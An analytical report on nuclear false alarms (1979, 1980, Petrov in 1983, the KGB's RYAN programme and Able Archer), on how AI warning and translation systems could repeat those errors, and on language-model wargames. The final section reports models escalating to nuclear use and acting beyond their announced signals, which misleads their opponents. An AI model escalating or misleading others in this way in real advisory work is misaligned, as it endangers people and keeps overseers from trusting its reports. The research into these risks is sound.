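An AI model that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment could become the shared processor in this calculation. Suppose a satellite wrongly reports a launch while a radar picks up a faint track that it would normally filter out as noise. A model trained to associate launches with tracks may then assign a higher probability that the track is a missile. If the screen reads "confirmed by radar", the officer will count two pieces of evidence, although the satellite's error produced much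 of the second. Sending the model's output to four command centres would repeat the problem of November 1979, when the screens matched because they shared a source.

Training could make this worse. Such a model would have to train partly on simulated nuclear attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. The 1979 test scenario was also a simulated attack, so a model trained on similar simulations might well have classified it as genuine with high confidence.

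AI could also help to expose a fault if it ran on separate equipment and received the sensors' data before any other program had combined them. It could alert officers if NORAD reported 200 missiles while working satellites and radars showed none. In June 1980, it could also have flagged that the missile counts kept changing and differed between SAC and the Pentagon. Checking for strange patterns would have been much less useful in November 1979, when the false attack looked realistic, but comparing the warning with the sensor data would have worked.

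Much of this checking does not need AI. NORAD used an ordinary program to compare outgoing messages with the original data, which dealt directly with the fault of June 1980. A learning system would be more useful for subtler faults, such as a sensor whose readings slowly drift. With either kind of program, officers would still need to see each sensor's own report beside the combined assessment, as they could at SAC in 1979.

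## The Soviet Union in 1983: a satellite alarm and a search for signs of attack

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missile launches, but the officer on duty did not believe the alarm. The same year, officers of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, were collecting signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack and using a computer to calculate how tempted Washington might be to launch one. The KGB was trying to establish what another government intended, which no sensor can record, whereas the satellite software had to identify a bright spot.

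### The alarm of 26 September

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes how the Soviet Union watched for missiles with ground radars and, later, with satellites, some of them in elongated orbits. The satellites did not cover all the American land-based missile fields until 1983, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was released in 2015. Radars on the Soviet border gave about 13 minutes' warning of a missile from those fields. The satellites and some new long-range radars raised that to about 30 minutes.

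Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow. He was on a 12-hour shift, and a computer there searched the satellite data for launches (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Just after midnight the alarm sounded for one missile. The computer then reported four more.

An investigation later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, according to the National Security Archive. The satellites viewed the missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rising rocket would stand out against dark space. That night, the sunlit clouds produced an infrared signal like that of a rocket's exhaust, where a launch would appear. The software presumably had ways of rejecting ordinary reflections, but it classified this one as a launch.

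Petrov's job was to pass any sign of a strike to his superiors. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says that he reported a false alarm, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says that he broke procedure by not informing his superiors. The military praised him, then questioned him repeatedly, and finally reprimanded him for errors in the logbook. This fits the first account slightly better, because such a reprimand would have been lenient for an officer who had told nobody about a missile warning.

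Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false come from his own later account. According to Physics Today, he said that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The radars could not have helped him at first, because even in a real attack those on the border would have detected nothing for about a quarter of an hour. The argument from numbers was sensible, but it depended on an assumption about American plans. In 1995, a single Norwegian rocket was enough to alarm Russian officers.

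Petrov's distrust of the satellites was the best founded of his three reasons. Podvig concludes that the warning system could detect a massive attack but that nobody could rely on it to detect individual launches. A report of five missiles was much closer to individual launches than to a massive attack. But Petrov gave his reasons years after he guessed correctly, and he may have remembered the guess as more reasoned than it was.

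Petrov had no power to start a nuclear war, though popular accounts say he prevented one. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that at most three political leaders could authorise nuclear use, and that in most cases they would have had no more than ten minutes to decide. If time was very short, the General Secretary of the Communist Party, Yuri Andropov, might have decided alone. His kidneys failed in late September. Relations with Washington were also bad that month because Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner. Russian forces' reported procedure in 1995 was to wait for nuclear explosions. If the same applied in 1983, Andropov would probably have responded to a report of an attack by waiting.

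### What KGB officers had to report

Andropov had run the KGB before he led the country. In May 1981 he and Leonid Brezhnev, then General Secretary, told a KGB conference in Moscow that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. They announced an operation to search for evidence of this, named RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It often appears in American documents as VRYAN, where the V stands for the Russian word for "surprise".

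*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA history, attributes RYAN partly to memories of June 1941, when Germany invaded an unprepared Soviet Union. Soviet planners also worried about the Pershing II missiles that NATO was due to deploy in West Germany in late 1983, which they calculated would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

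The operation is unusually well documented because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, copied some of its instructions, and files survived in East Germany. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes both sets of documents. A telegram of February 1983 gave the London office seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find possible evacuation sites, check how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks as well as the people who would make a nuclear decision. By October the KGB had filled seven binders with possible indicators.

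The KGB's list of indicators eventually reached 292 entries. An East German copy of its *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes the order to launch missiles and the removal of nuclear weapons from storage, but most entries are much less direct. Officers were to note whether many official cars were in the White House car park, whether former presidents were arriving in Washington, and whether officials were leaving dinners early. Other indicators included a blood donation campaign, transfers of bank assets to Switzerland, the mass slaughter of livestock, and the closure of the largest museums, for which the stated reason might be a pretext. The catalogue dates from the year after the scare, so it shows how the search developed but not exactly what officers were looking for in 1983.

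Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three commentators on the East German files, calls the scheme anachronistic because it suited a war that countries spend weeks mobilising for. A third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have fired without preparations such as slaughtering cattle. He also thinks some indicators described how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive finds the full catalogue of indicators more rational than earlier accounts suggested. The watchers had, for example, identified the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. The KGB needed these indirect signs because neither it nor the East German service had an agent who could report an American decision to attack.

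### The computer model

The KGB also put a computer model into service in 1979. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 people entered new data. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70 for a margin of safety, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

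The model's output was therefore a measure of relative strength, not a warning that an attack was coming. The KGB analysts added an assumption about American motives, that a much stronger United States might be inclined to attack. The United States had been far stronger in the 1950s and had not attacked, but the model could not reflect this if its designers had already decided what superiority would lead to.

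It is unclear how much influence the score had. Monthly reports reportedly went to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and most of its members had trained as engineers, which may have made a single number more persuasive. A partly censored passage of the American review contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. But the review found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score or that the computer had any connection to military operations.

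Fischer found no sign in the East German files that the KGB had ranked or weighted its indicators, but he did find mentions of software problems that were apparently never solved. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, doubted that Soviet computer projects would ever work as planned. Fischer's finding is compatible with the American description if the weights applied to factories, armies and currency reserves, while officers still judged the car parks and blood drives themselves. However, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) says that the database also included indicators from agents. The American reviewers admitted that they had never seen the individual elements, so neither account can be checked.

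### How the search could confirm itself

In February 1983 the KGB told its offices in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Officers felt pressure to report something, although a report of no activity could have been useful evidence against an attack. Gordievsky described "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment", in which officers had to report alarming information they did not believe, and Moscow, alarmed by it, asked for more. None of the London officers who worked on RYAN thought an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and some suspected that their own office had encouraged the mistake by sending alarmist reports.

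A long list also makes a blank report unlikely, even without pressure. By 1986 the East Germans said they could cover 226 of the indicators. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 2% chance of appearing in any fortnight for some ordinary reason, independently of the others. An average fortnight would then produce four or five signs of nuclear war, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.98²²⁶, or about 1%. To interpret those signs, Moscow needed to know how many appeared in a normal fortnight. The catalogue often lists activity that is "unusual" or more than usual, without defining the usual level.

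The search itself could also have produced some entries. Officers had instructions to report closer surveillance of Soviet citizens and stronger countermeasures against Soviet intelligence. Under RYAN, more Soviet officers looked for American military plans, and the FBI began to notice the increase in 1982. If the FBI responded by following more Soviet officials, it would have given the KGB another indicator.

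American deception may have added to the problem. The FBI told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that some double agents had given the Soviets material on military programmes that could suggest preparations for a pre-emptive attack. Whoever approved that material was probably thinking about the agents' credibility rather than how a frightened analyst in Moscow would interpret it.

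RYAN reporting proved hard to stop and continued until at least April 1989. A September 1987 report with a title about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack recorded plans to eliminate nuclear missiles.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at the end of a larger series called Autumn Forge, and the National Security Archive notes that Soviet analysts at the time referred to Able Archer as Autumn Forge.

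Several features of the 1983 version could have looked like preparations for war. According to Jones and colleagues, aircraft had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence during Autumn Forge. In Able Archer itself, commanders moved to alternate war headquarters and used new procedures for nuclear release. In messages sent beforehand, imaginary forces moved through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Participants also made numerous slips of the tongue, calling B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

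Several of these matched entries in the catalogue that the KGB later compiled, which lists airlifts to Europe, changes in military communications and the activation of NATO's nuclear consultations. Knowing that it was an exercise did not rule out preparations for an attack, because the KGB also told officers in the catalogue to suspect that forces might raise their readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises".

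The Soviet military responded to the exercise by flying more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than for earlier exercises, and suspending all other flights from 4 to 10 November. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) says that signals intelligence showed the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, preparing to use nuclear weapons immediately. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and listed the start of a countdown to a first strike as one of several possible explanations.

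Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces. The exercise ended and the Soviet forces stood down. The American review called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. An officer could reasonably have raised the alert level when the other side was moving nuclear weapons, but that would have given Soviet officers a real American alert to report.

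### How dangerous it was

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real risk of imminent war, and treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The 1990 review rejected this view. It expressed little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviet side, and judged that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike. It said the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

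They had access to American intelligence files and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They reported no interviews with Soviet officials and recommended that the government conduct some. Their evidence is stronger on what Soviet forces did than on what Soviet leaders believed. Documents published since then help show what the leaders believed. The National Security Archive (2018) concludes from a speech by Andropov, warnings at Politburo level and other Soviet records that senior officials feared, "to varying degrees", a first strike under cover of the autumn exercises.

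Sceptics have good evidence too. In Schaefer and colleagues, Fischer quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he did not think Washington would dare use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that its allies would also oppose a first strike. Fischer, who admits he was once mesmerised by the tone of Gordievsky's telegrams, now thinks the Soviets were nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots". Soviet and East German intelligence also had well-placed agents in NATO headquarters, who could have reported that Able Archer was an exercise.

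Some historians argue that RYAN was not yet working in November 1983 and so could not have reported an attack. An East German summary dated 7 November, the day the exercise began, partly supports them. It records the KGB's head of foreign intelligence saying that no central decisions on the problem had yet been made. The KGB set up its special RYAN division only in July 1984, and systematic East German collection began in 1985. But the London office had been under orders to send reports since February 1983. An unfinished system could still have passed alarming telegrams to Moscow, perhaps with fewer people there to question them.

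The Soviet military probably took serious precautions, but probably nobody in Moscow was close to ordering an attack. The danger lay mostly in what each side might have done next. The suspension of flights began three days before Able Archer did, so it cannot have been a panicked reaction to the simulated nuclear release. No Soviet document from that week has shown leaders discussing a strike, although no RYAN report from November 1983 has become public either.

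The 1990 review also criticised American analysts for choosing the most likely explanation and defending it, instead of setting out each serious possibility and estimating both its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that in 1984 there was a 90% chance that Soviet alarm was propaganda and a 10% chance that it was genuine. If mistaking genuine alarm for propaganda would do 1,000 units of harm and mistaking propaganda for genuine alarm would do 10, the expected harm is 100 from dismissing the alarm and 9 from believing it. These figures are invented, but they show why a president needed to hear about the less likely explanation.

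### Labelling a signal and inferring an intention

Petrov's computer and the KGB's model were both wrong or misleading, but the satellite error was much easier to discover. Within half an hour, everyone would have known whether the five missiles existed, and radar could check for them by a different physical method. Engineers could trace the error to sunlight and test an improved program against real rocket launches, since the United States regularly tested missiles and launched satellites.

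Nobody could check an inferred intention in this way. If no attack came in November, an analyst could conclude that there had never been a plan, or that Washington had postponed it because Soviet forces were ready. Unlike a false report of a missile, a false belief about hostile intent may also become true, because a government that acts on it can give its rival a reason to become hostile. The KGB also had very little experience to learn from. The Soviet Union had suffered one great surprise attack, with tanks and aircraft in 1941, and the KGB used that war to decide what mattered in a nuclear one.

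### What an AI system could repeat

Governments might well want an AI system to infer intentions, because the task involves more material than analysts can read. Such a system could share RYAN's main fault if its designers asked it only to find signs of attack. An LLM asked for evidence that a rival is preparing for war can usually find some in a large collection of reports, and a fluent summary would hide how ordinary the items were. Officials could also give a single score the authority that engineers on the Politburo may have given the KGB's number. A later section describes how LLMs make decisions in simulated crises.

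Counting related signs separately is another likely error. Suppose ten indicators appear, each three times as common before an attack as at other times. A program that treats them as independent will multiply ten threes together and calculate that the evidence favours an attack by about 59,000 to 1. But one exercise can produce an airlift, new radio procedures, protective suits and a move to another headquarters. If a scheduled exercise explains all ten indicators, they may add almost nothing to the evidence for an attack. The program would need data about the exercise, and its designers would have to let that data reduce the score even though an attacker could use an exercise as cover.

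Better software cannot supply missing examples of nuclear attacks or guarantee that none of its source documents were planted by a rival. An AI system would rely on the same deceptive double agents as a human analyst, and would be less likely to detect signs of deception such as nervousness.

Software could avoid other faults of RYAN. It could record how full a car park is on every ordinary evening for years, so that analysts would know what counted as unusual. Designers could make it look for signs that no attack is coming, such as officials taking holidays as planned, and report which indicators of attack were absent. They could require it to give the best case for each competing explanation, as the 1990 review recommended for human analysts, and to show which reports came from the same source. They could also test it on past crises that ended peacefully and count how often it predicted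 war. None of this would prove that it could recognise a real decision to attack, but it would expose a system that often reported one when there was none.

A program would also not send alarming reports to please Moscow, unless its training had rewarded it for finding threats. But the KGB's sceptics were useful. In 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed revising and that officers had to avoid being deceived by them. Wolf noted that analysts must keep asking whether events really amounted to a crisis. The two officers in London had already complained that the whole premise was wrong. If software had filled in their fortnightly report, Moscow might have received the same list of indicators without anyone in London having to decide whether to believe it.

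## A 2026 test of machine translation in emergencies

In emergency messages, as in crisis diplomacy, a small change in wording can change what the reader does next. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested four programs on text about the Covid-19 pandemic. They then checked whether translated disaster warnings still seemed as urgent as the originals.

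### Scores on pandemic text

The pandemic test used TICO-19, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, medical papers, news reports and aid agencies' messages that people had translated from English. It has about 2,000 test sentences per language, and the study covered 30 languages. All four programs are free to download, which matters to small aid organisations. NLLB-200, from Meta, is a dedicated translation system. X-ALMA is an LLM adapted for translation, and Aya-101 is an LLM trained on 101 languages. Llama 3.2, also from Meta, is a small general-purpose LLM that officially supports only eight languages.

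The main score, spBLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of word pieces a translation shares with a human one. As a rule of thumb, Ticona and Anastasopoulos take a score below 20 to mean that a translation has lost a lot of important information, and a score above 35 to mean that it is understandable. They would want a score above 40 for translations used to follow a developing situation. The table gives scores for translation into English, then from English, rounded to whole numbers.

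| Language | NLLB-200 | Aya-101 | Llama 3.2 | X-ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 43 / 33 | 36 / 30 | 28 / 14 | 54 / 3 |
| Chinese | 49 / 34 | 25 / 31 | 13 / 21 | 14 / 6 |
| Urdu | 32 / 37 | 33 / 22 | 17 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Hindi | 39 / 29 | 44 / 30 | 26 / 13 | 7 / 2 |
| Persian | 57 / 58 | 36 / 27 | 24 / 5 | 8 / 56 |

In translation into English, which a government would need to read foreign messages in English, the best program scored above 40 for every language here except Urdu, where none reached 35. Translation from English was usually worse. Across all the languages, NLLB-200 averaged 41 into English and 32 from English.

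Some of these numbers look wrong, so the table is a rough guide at best. X-ALMA scored 54 from Russian but 3 into it, and the pattern was reversed for Persian. NLLB-200 scored only 6 into Latin American Spanish, a language with abundant training text, while Aya-101 scored 47. Incorrect settings seem a more likely cause than poor ability in the language. NLLB-200's scores into Russian and Urdu also match its results on a different measure to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

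### How one word changes a threat

Even a correct score is weak evidence of whether a program would preserve a threat. Each row below changes one feature of an invented warning from one government to another: "If your ships do not leave the strait, our forces may attack them."

| Feature changed | Resulting sentence | How the threat changes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Because your ships do not leave the strait, our forces may attack them. | The grounds for an attack already exist, so withdrawing may not help. |
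| "May" to "will" | If your ships do not leave the strait, our forces will attack them. | The sender has made a commitment and would look weak if it did nothing. |
| Negation | If your ships leave the strait, our forces may attack them. | Withdrawing now looks like the dangerous choice. |
| Who acts | If your ships do not leave the strait, our ally's forces may attack them. | The sender seems to be passing on a warning about someone else. |

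These errors can have ordinary causes. Chinese speakers often leave out the word for "if" and rely on context. A Russian writer can use a plural verb with no subject, so an English translator must decide who is acting or word the sentence to leave that open. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) used LLMs to look for critical errors in English–German translation. Its instructions to the models covered reversed negations, changes in the strength of words like "may", and wrong names or numbers, but had no separate category for lost conditions.

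BLEU, the older word-based score from which spBLEU derives, shows how little such an error can cost. Its formula is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also appear in the human version, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the human version is the original warning. Changing "may" to "will" leaves 12 of 13 words correct, 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 7 of 10 sequences of four, for a score of 79 out of 100. "If your ships stay in the strait, our forces may attack them" means the same as the original but scores only 58. The harmless paraphrase loses far more points than the error that turns a possible attack into a promised one.

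All the sentences in the table are also fluent, so nothing prompts the reader to check them. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, argues that smoother output has made mistakes harder to detect. His own example, though, is a mistake anyone would question, unlike "will attack", which reads naturally. A Chinese university's sign welcomed new and old teachers and students to its dining hall, but ChatGPT's version welcomed new teachers to dine "before they pass away". Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and the program had divided the characters in the wrong places.

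### The same message, rated in different languages

For the urgency test, Ticona and Anastasopoulos had a small version of ChatGPT write disaster messages at six levels, from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". They selected and edited 100, then used a small version of NLLB-200 to translate them into 29 languages. (The February preprint gives 35 languages; the version published in June gives 29.)

Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi rated the messages. Each read half of them in English and the other half in their own language. The four groups gave similar spreads of ratings, and most changes after translation were small. For example, two-thirds of the messages rated "Very Low" in English were rated "Low" in translation. But a few fell from "Critical" to "Not Urgent", perhaps because the program had mistranslated words such as "immediately". Only one person rated each translated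 message, so some of these changes may reflect differences between raters.

Llama 3.2 then rated the messages, with its instructions translated into the same language as the message. Its ratings varied far more. It rated one scenario "Not Urgent" in Chinese, "High" in English and "Critical" in Latin American Spanish. The preprint identifies this scenario only as Scenario 2, but the published version prints a message with the same three ratings. The message warns that high winds might do slight damage and asks for help tying down loose items and cutting back trees.

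"Not Urgent" is arguably the most sensible of the three ratings. The English rating was already too high before translation, and the Spanish text still mentions only minor damage. The error therefore seems to come more from the rating model than from the translation program.

In another case, the translation may have contributed to the model's error. The model rated a message about a major gas leak "Critical" in English, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. The Chinese version renders "major gas" as *daqi*, which normally means "atmosphere". But it still says that teams must go immediately, so a careful reader would not have dismissed it.

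The published examples are the ones on which the ratings disagreed most. Llama 3.2 also often refused to answer or answered outside the six levels, and it gave usable ratings for at least 80% of messages in only 14 of 30 languages. In those 14 it tended to exaggerate, and just over half of the messages it rated "Medium" in English rose to "High" in translation. If a warning centre used such a model to sort incoming messages, two governments could send the same message in different languages and have it ranked differently.

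None of the text in the test was diplomatic or military. A machine wrote the messages, and the raters were graduate students, not emergency staff. The researchers ran the test in 2025 on small or older models. The results show that the language of a message can change an automated rating, but they do not show how often a current system would make that mistake with a note from a foreign ministry.

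### Larger and newer systems

In *ITALERT*, Staiano, Han and colleagues (2025) tested more capable programs on advice from Italy's civil protection department. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google Translate each translated 440 passages into English. The passages covered eight kinds of emergency, including floods, earthquakes and nuclear risk. Professional linguists found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's passages and 53% of Google's. Most errors were slight, and clumsy style was the most common kind for both programs, but about 7% of passages had severe errors.

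Linguists counted 728 errors in Google Translate's output and 611 in ChatGPT's, although Google had the better BLEU score. Google rendered Italian advice to keep cupboards shut in an earthquake as "use a stopper to open the doors of the furniture". It also translated an evacuation order as an "order to stay away", which ChatGPT got right. Another error turned "alert phase" into "attention phase". Nuclear risk made up about a ninth of the Italian text, but the study gives no separate score for it. The text was advice to the public, which has little in common with a message between governments.

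Results from 2026 are more encouraging for major languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested models by having them translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. Another LLM compared each result with the original. Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, passed 95% of the time on a chain through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and 98% on one that included Persian. It averaged only 59% on the two chains with less widely documented languages, such as Hausa and Quechua.

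The judge deducted five points for each error that altered the meaning, and the pass mark was 80, so a text with four such errors could still pass if scores started at 100. Gemini 3 Flash's average fell to 71% on a separate set of sentences with idioms, double meanings and other known difficulties.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, deliberately collected 3,456 examples that most leading programs mistranslated, each with written rules for what a correct translation must get right. In one, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, but every program shown used a feminine Czech word for "nurse". On the benchmark's evaluation set, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules about 40% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third, and Google Translate less than 4%. These figures don't measure typical quality, because contributors kept only the hard cases.

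The models' average rose from 7% to 90% once they saw the rules, but reached only 13% when they had to write their own rules first. They could usually avoid a trap that someone had pointed out, but seldom found one themselves. A specialist could tell a program that Chinese diplomats and missile officers use *weishe* differently, but only if the specialist already knew about the difference.

People who knew both languages also missed some of these errors. They initially gave the human translations an average score of 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations 77. After reading the rules, they gave the human translations 91 and Gemini's 68.

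Negation seems to be less of a problem in translation than the invented warning might suggest. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the models it tested preserved negation almost perfectly in most languages. Chinese to English appeared to be an exception, but about 90% of the flagged cases had simply used an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear". Models have more trouble with negation when they answer questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for instance by naming Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. An official could therefore receive a correct translation and then a wrong answer from a chatbot about what the message ruled out.

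These results show a much smaller problem for plain sentences in Russian or Chinese. The evidence on urgency is weaker, since Ticona and Anastasopoulos used only one model for their ratings. They cite a study of health messages in South Asian languages in which larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, judged urgency less well when the messages were typed in Latin letters, a weakness that better translation alone would not correct.

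### Why translating back can miss an error

Someone who cannot read a translation may ask a program to translate it back into the original language, then compare the result with the original text. This method, called back-translation, reveals an error only if the error still appears in the text that has been translated back.

The Chinese note about missile units shows how translating a message back into its original language can hide an error. A program might produce "are moving" when the sender meant "will move". If a second program translates the English back, it may produce the same tenseless Chinese verb, so the two Chinese texts match exactly although the English is wrong. Translating back can also hide errors in number. *SemMT* (2020) points out that Chinese and Japanese nouns are the same in the singular and plural, so "a missile" and "missiles" could both return as the original word.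 Likewise, "deterrence" would probably return as *weishe* even where a missile officer had meant "coercion".

The second program can also repair a mistake. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, reviews earlier work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back perfectly. Modern programs may do this by guessing the likely meaning of a faulty sentence. If a foreign version of the invented warning had lost its "not", a program might restore it because a threat against ships that leave makes little sense. The second program may also introduce an error when it translates a correct version back. As *SemMT* notes, a bad result does not show which of the two translations failed.

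Back-translation is still useful for deciding what to check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested it on 3,000 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewing the most suspicious fifth would have caught 67% of the major errors. But only 23% of the translations in that fifth had a major error, and the sample deliberately included many risky passages. *INVAR-Agri* describes a study of 52 users in which back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations. *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2019) reports better results with Czech speakers who used back-translation to write questions in German, which they did not know.

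Those Czech speakers wrote the messages, so they could compare the returned Czech with what they had written. An American who receives a Russian message would have to compare the original Russian with the Russian translated back from English. That takes either another program or someone who reads Russian, and that person could check the English against the original.

### Where governments use machine translation

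The clearest public evidence of official use of machine translation comes from civilian services. Wang collected press reports of immigration and health services relying on online translation. In 2019 the BBC reported that a manual for US immigration staff called pasting text into tools such as Google Translate "the most efficient approach" for vetting refugees. In a British survey that Wang cites, a third of 2,520 public service workers had used machine translation at work, and 72% said their training had never mentioned it. Over half of the users did their work translations on personal devices.

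Much less is public about armed forces and intelligence services. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a programme called LORELEI that developed translation for languages such as Arabic and Swahili, but that does not show what commands use today. Mishra and Reiner mention translation briefly and name no system. Pentagon staff with access to GenAI.mil have probably used it to translate, but its published user numbers do not show how often, and they are no guide to allied commands such as NATO's.

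None of this shows that machine translation is used on a nuclear channel between leaders. The detailed public records of the Washington–Moscow hotline describe human translators in 1967, and a government that has since added software would have reason to keep it secret. Informal use would be even harder to detect from outside. A translator in a hurry could use a program to produce a first draft, correct it and pass it on without mentioning the software, and neither the leader nor the other government would know that some of the wording was machine-generated.

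## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An official who reads a correct translation must still judge whether the sender means what the message says. An LLM that summarises foreign messages for the official may make part of that judgement. Outside researchers cannot observe this in a real crisis, so they have used games and written scenarios in which LLMs play national leaders or advise them.

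Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues began this line of work in 2024. In each of their games, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one of five models controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, without a predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare. These counts don't show how the models interpreted one another.

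### A nuclear game between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

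On every turn, each model assessed the other side's credibility, forecast its next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. It picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne showed the models only descriptions of the options, but gave each option a hidden number: 60 for artillery exchanges, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher-numbered option gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. At nuclear levels, a random accident could raise a model's choice by one to three steps, and only that side was told it was an accident.

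Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure is an upper limit because he counted every choice numbered 450 or more, and two of those options only threaten or prepare a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a lower choice. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. They had little reason to concede under the rules, since the side that chose the lower option lost ground and the score was based on territory rather than lives.

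### How the models judged each other's signals

Both sides signalled and acted simultaneously. According to the fullest description of the rules, a model saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, along with the opponent's actual action and a note on whether the two matched. (Another passage describes signals as communication within a turn, which is inconsistent with this.) The models therefore had to predict what a state would do from a record of what it had said and done, without having to decide whether to believe an announcement about the current turn. Intelligence analysts make similar predictions, though nobody scores theirs.

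The table shows how each model behaved, how its opponents rated it, and how often its own forecasts were at least 200 points too low. Opponents rated whether a model's recent actions had matched its signals.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went beyond signal | Rated "highly credible" | Rated "not credible" | Own forecast far too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 51% | 8% | 6% |
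| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 52% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 21% | 21% | 8% |

Opponents' credibility ratings closely followed each model's average consistency. They gave low ratings to Gemini, the least consistent model, and almost equal ratings to Claude and GPT-5.2. But Claude's consistency depended on the stakes. It matched its signal in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. Payne found that opponents failed to adjust to Claude's pattern, although they had the evidence. A single credibility rating was least useful in the nuclear phase of a game, when a mistake would do the most harm.

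Even the 84% match rate depends on a loose standard. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal, and all the conventional options lie between 3 and 100. If a state had announced comprehensive sanctions and then sent in ground troops under sustained bombardment, that would have counted as a match.

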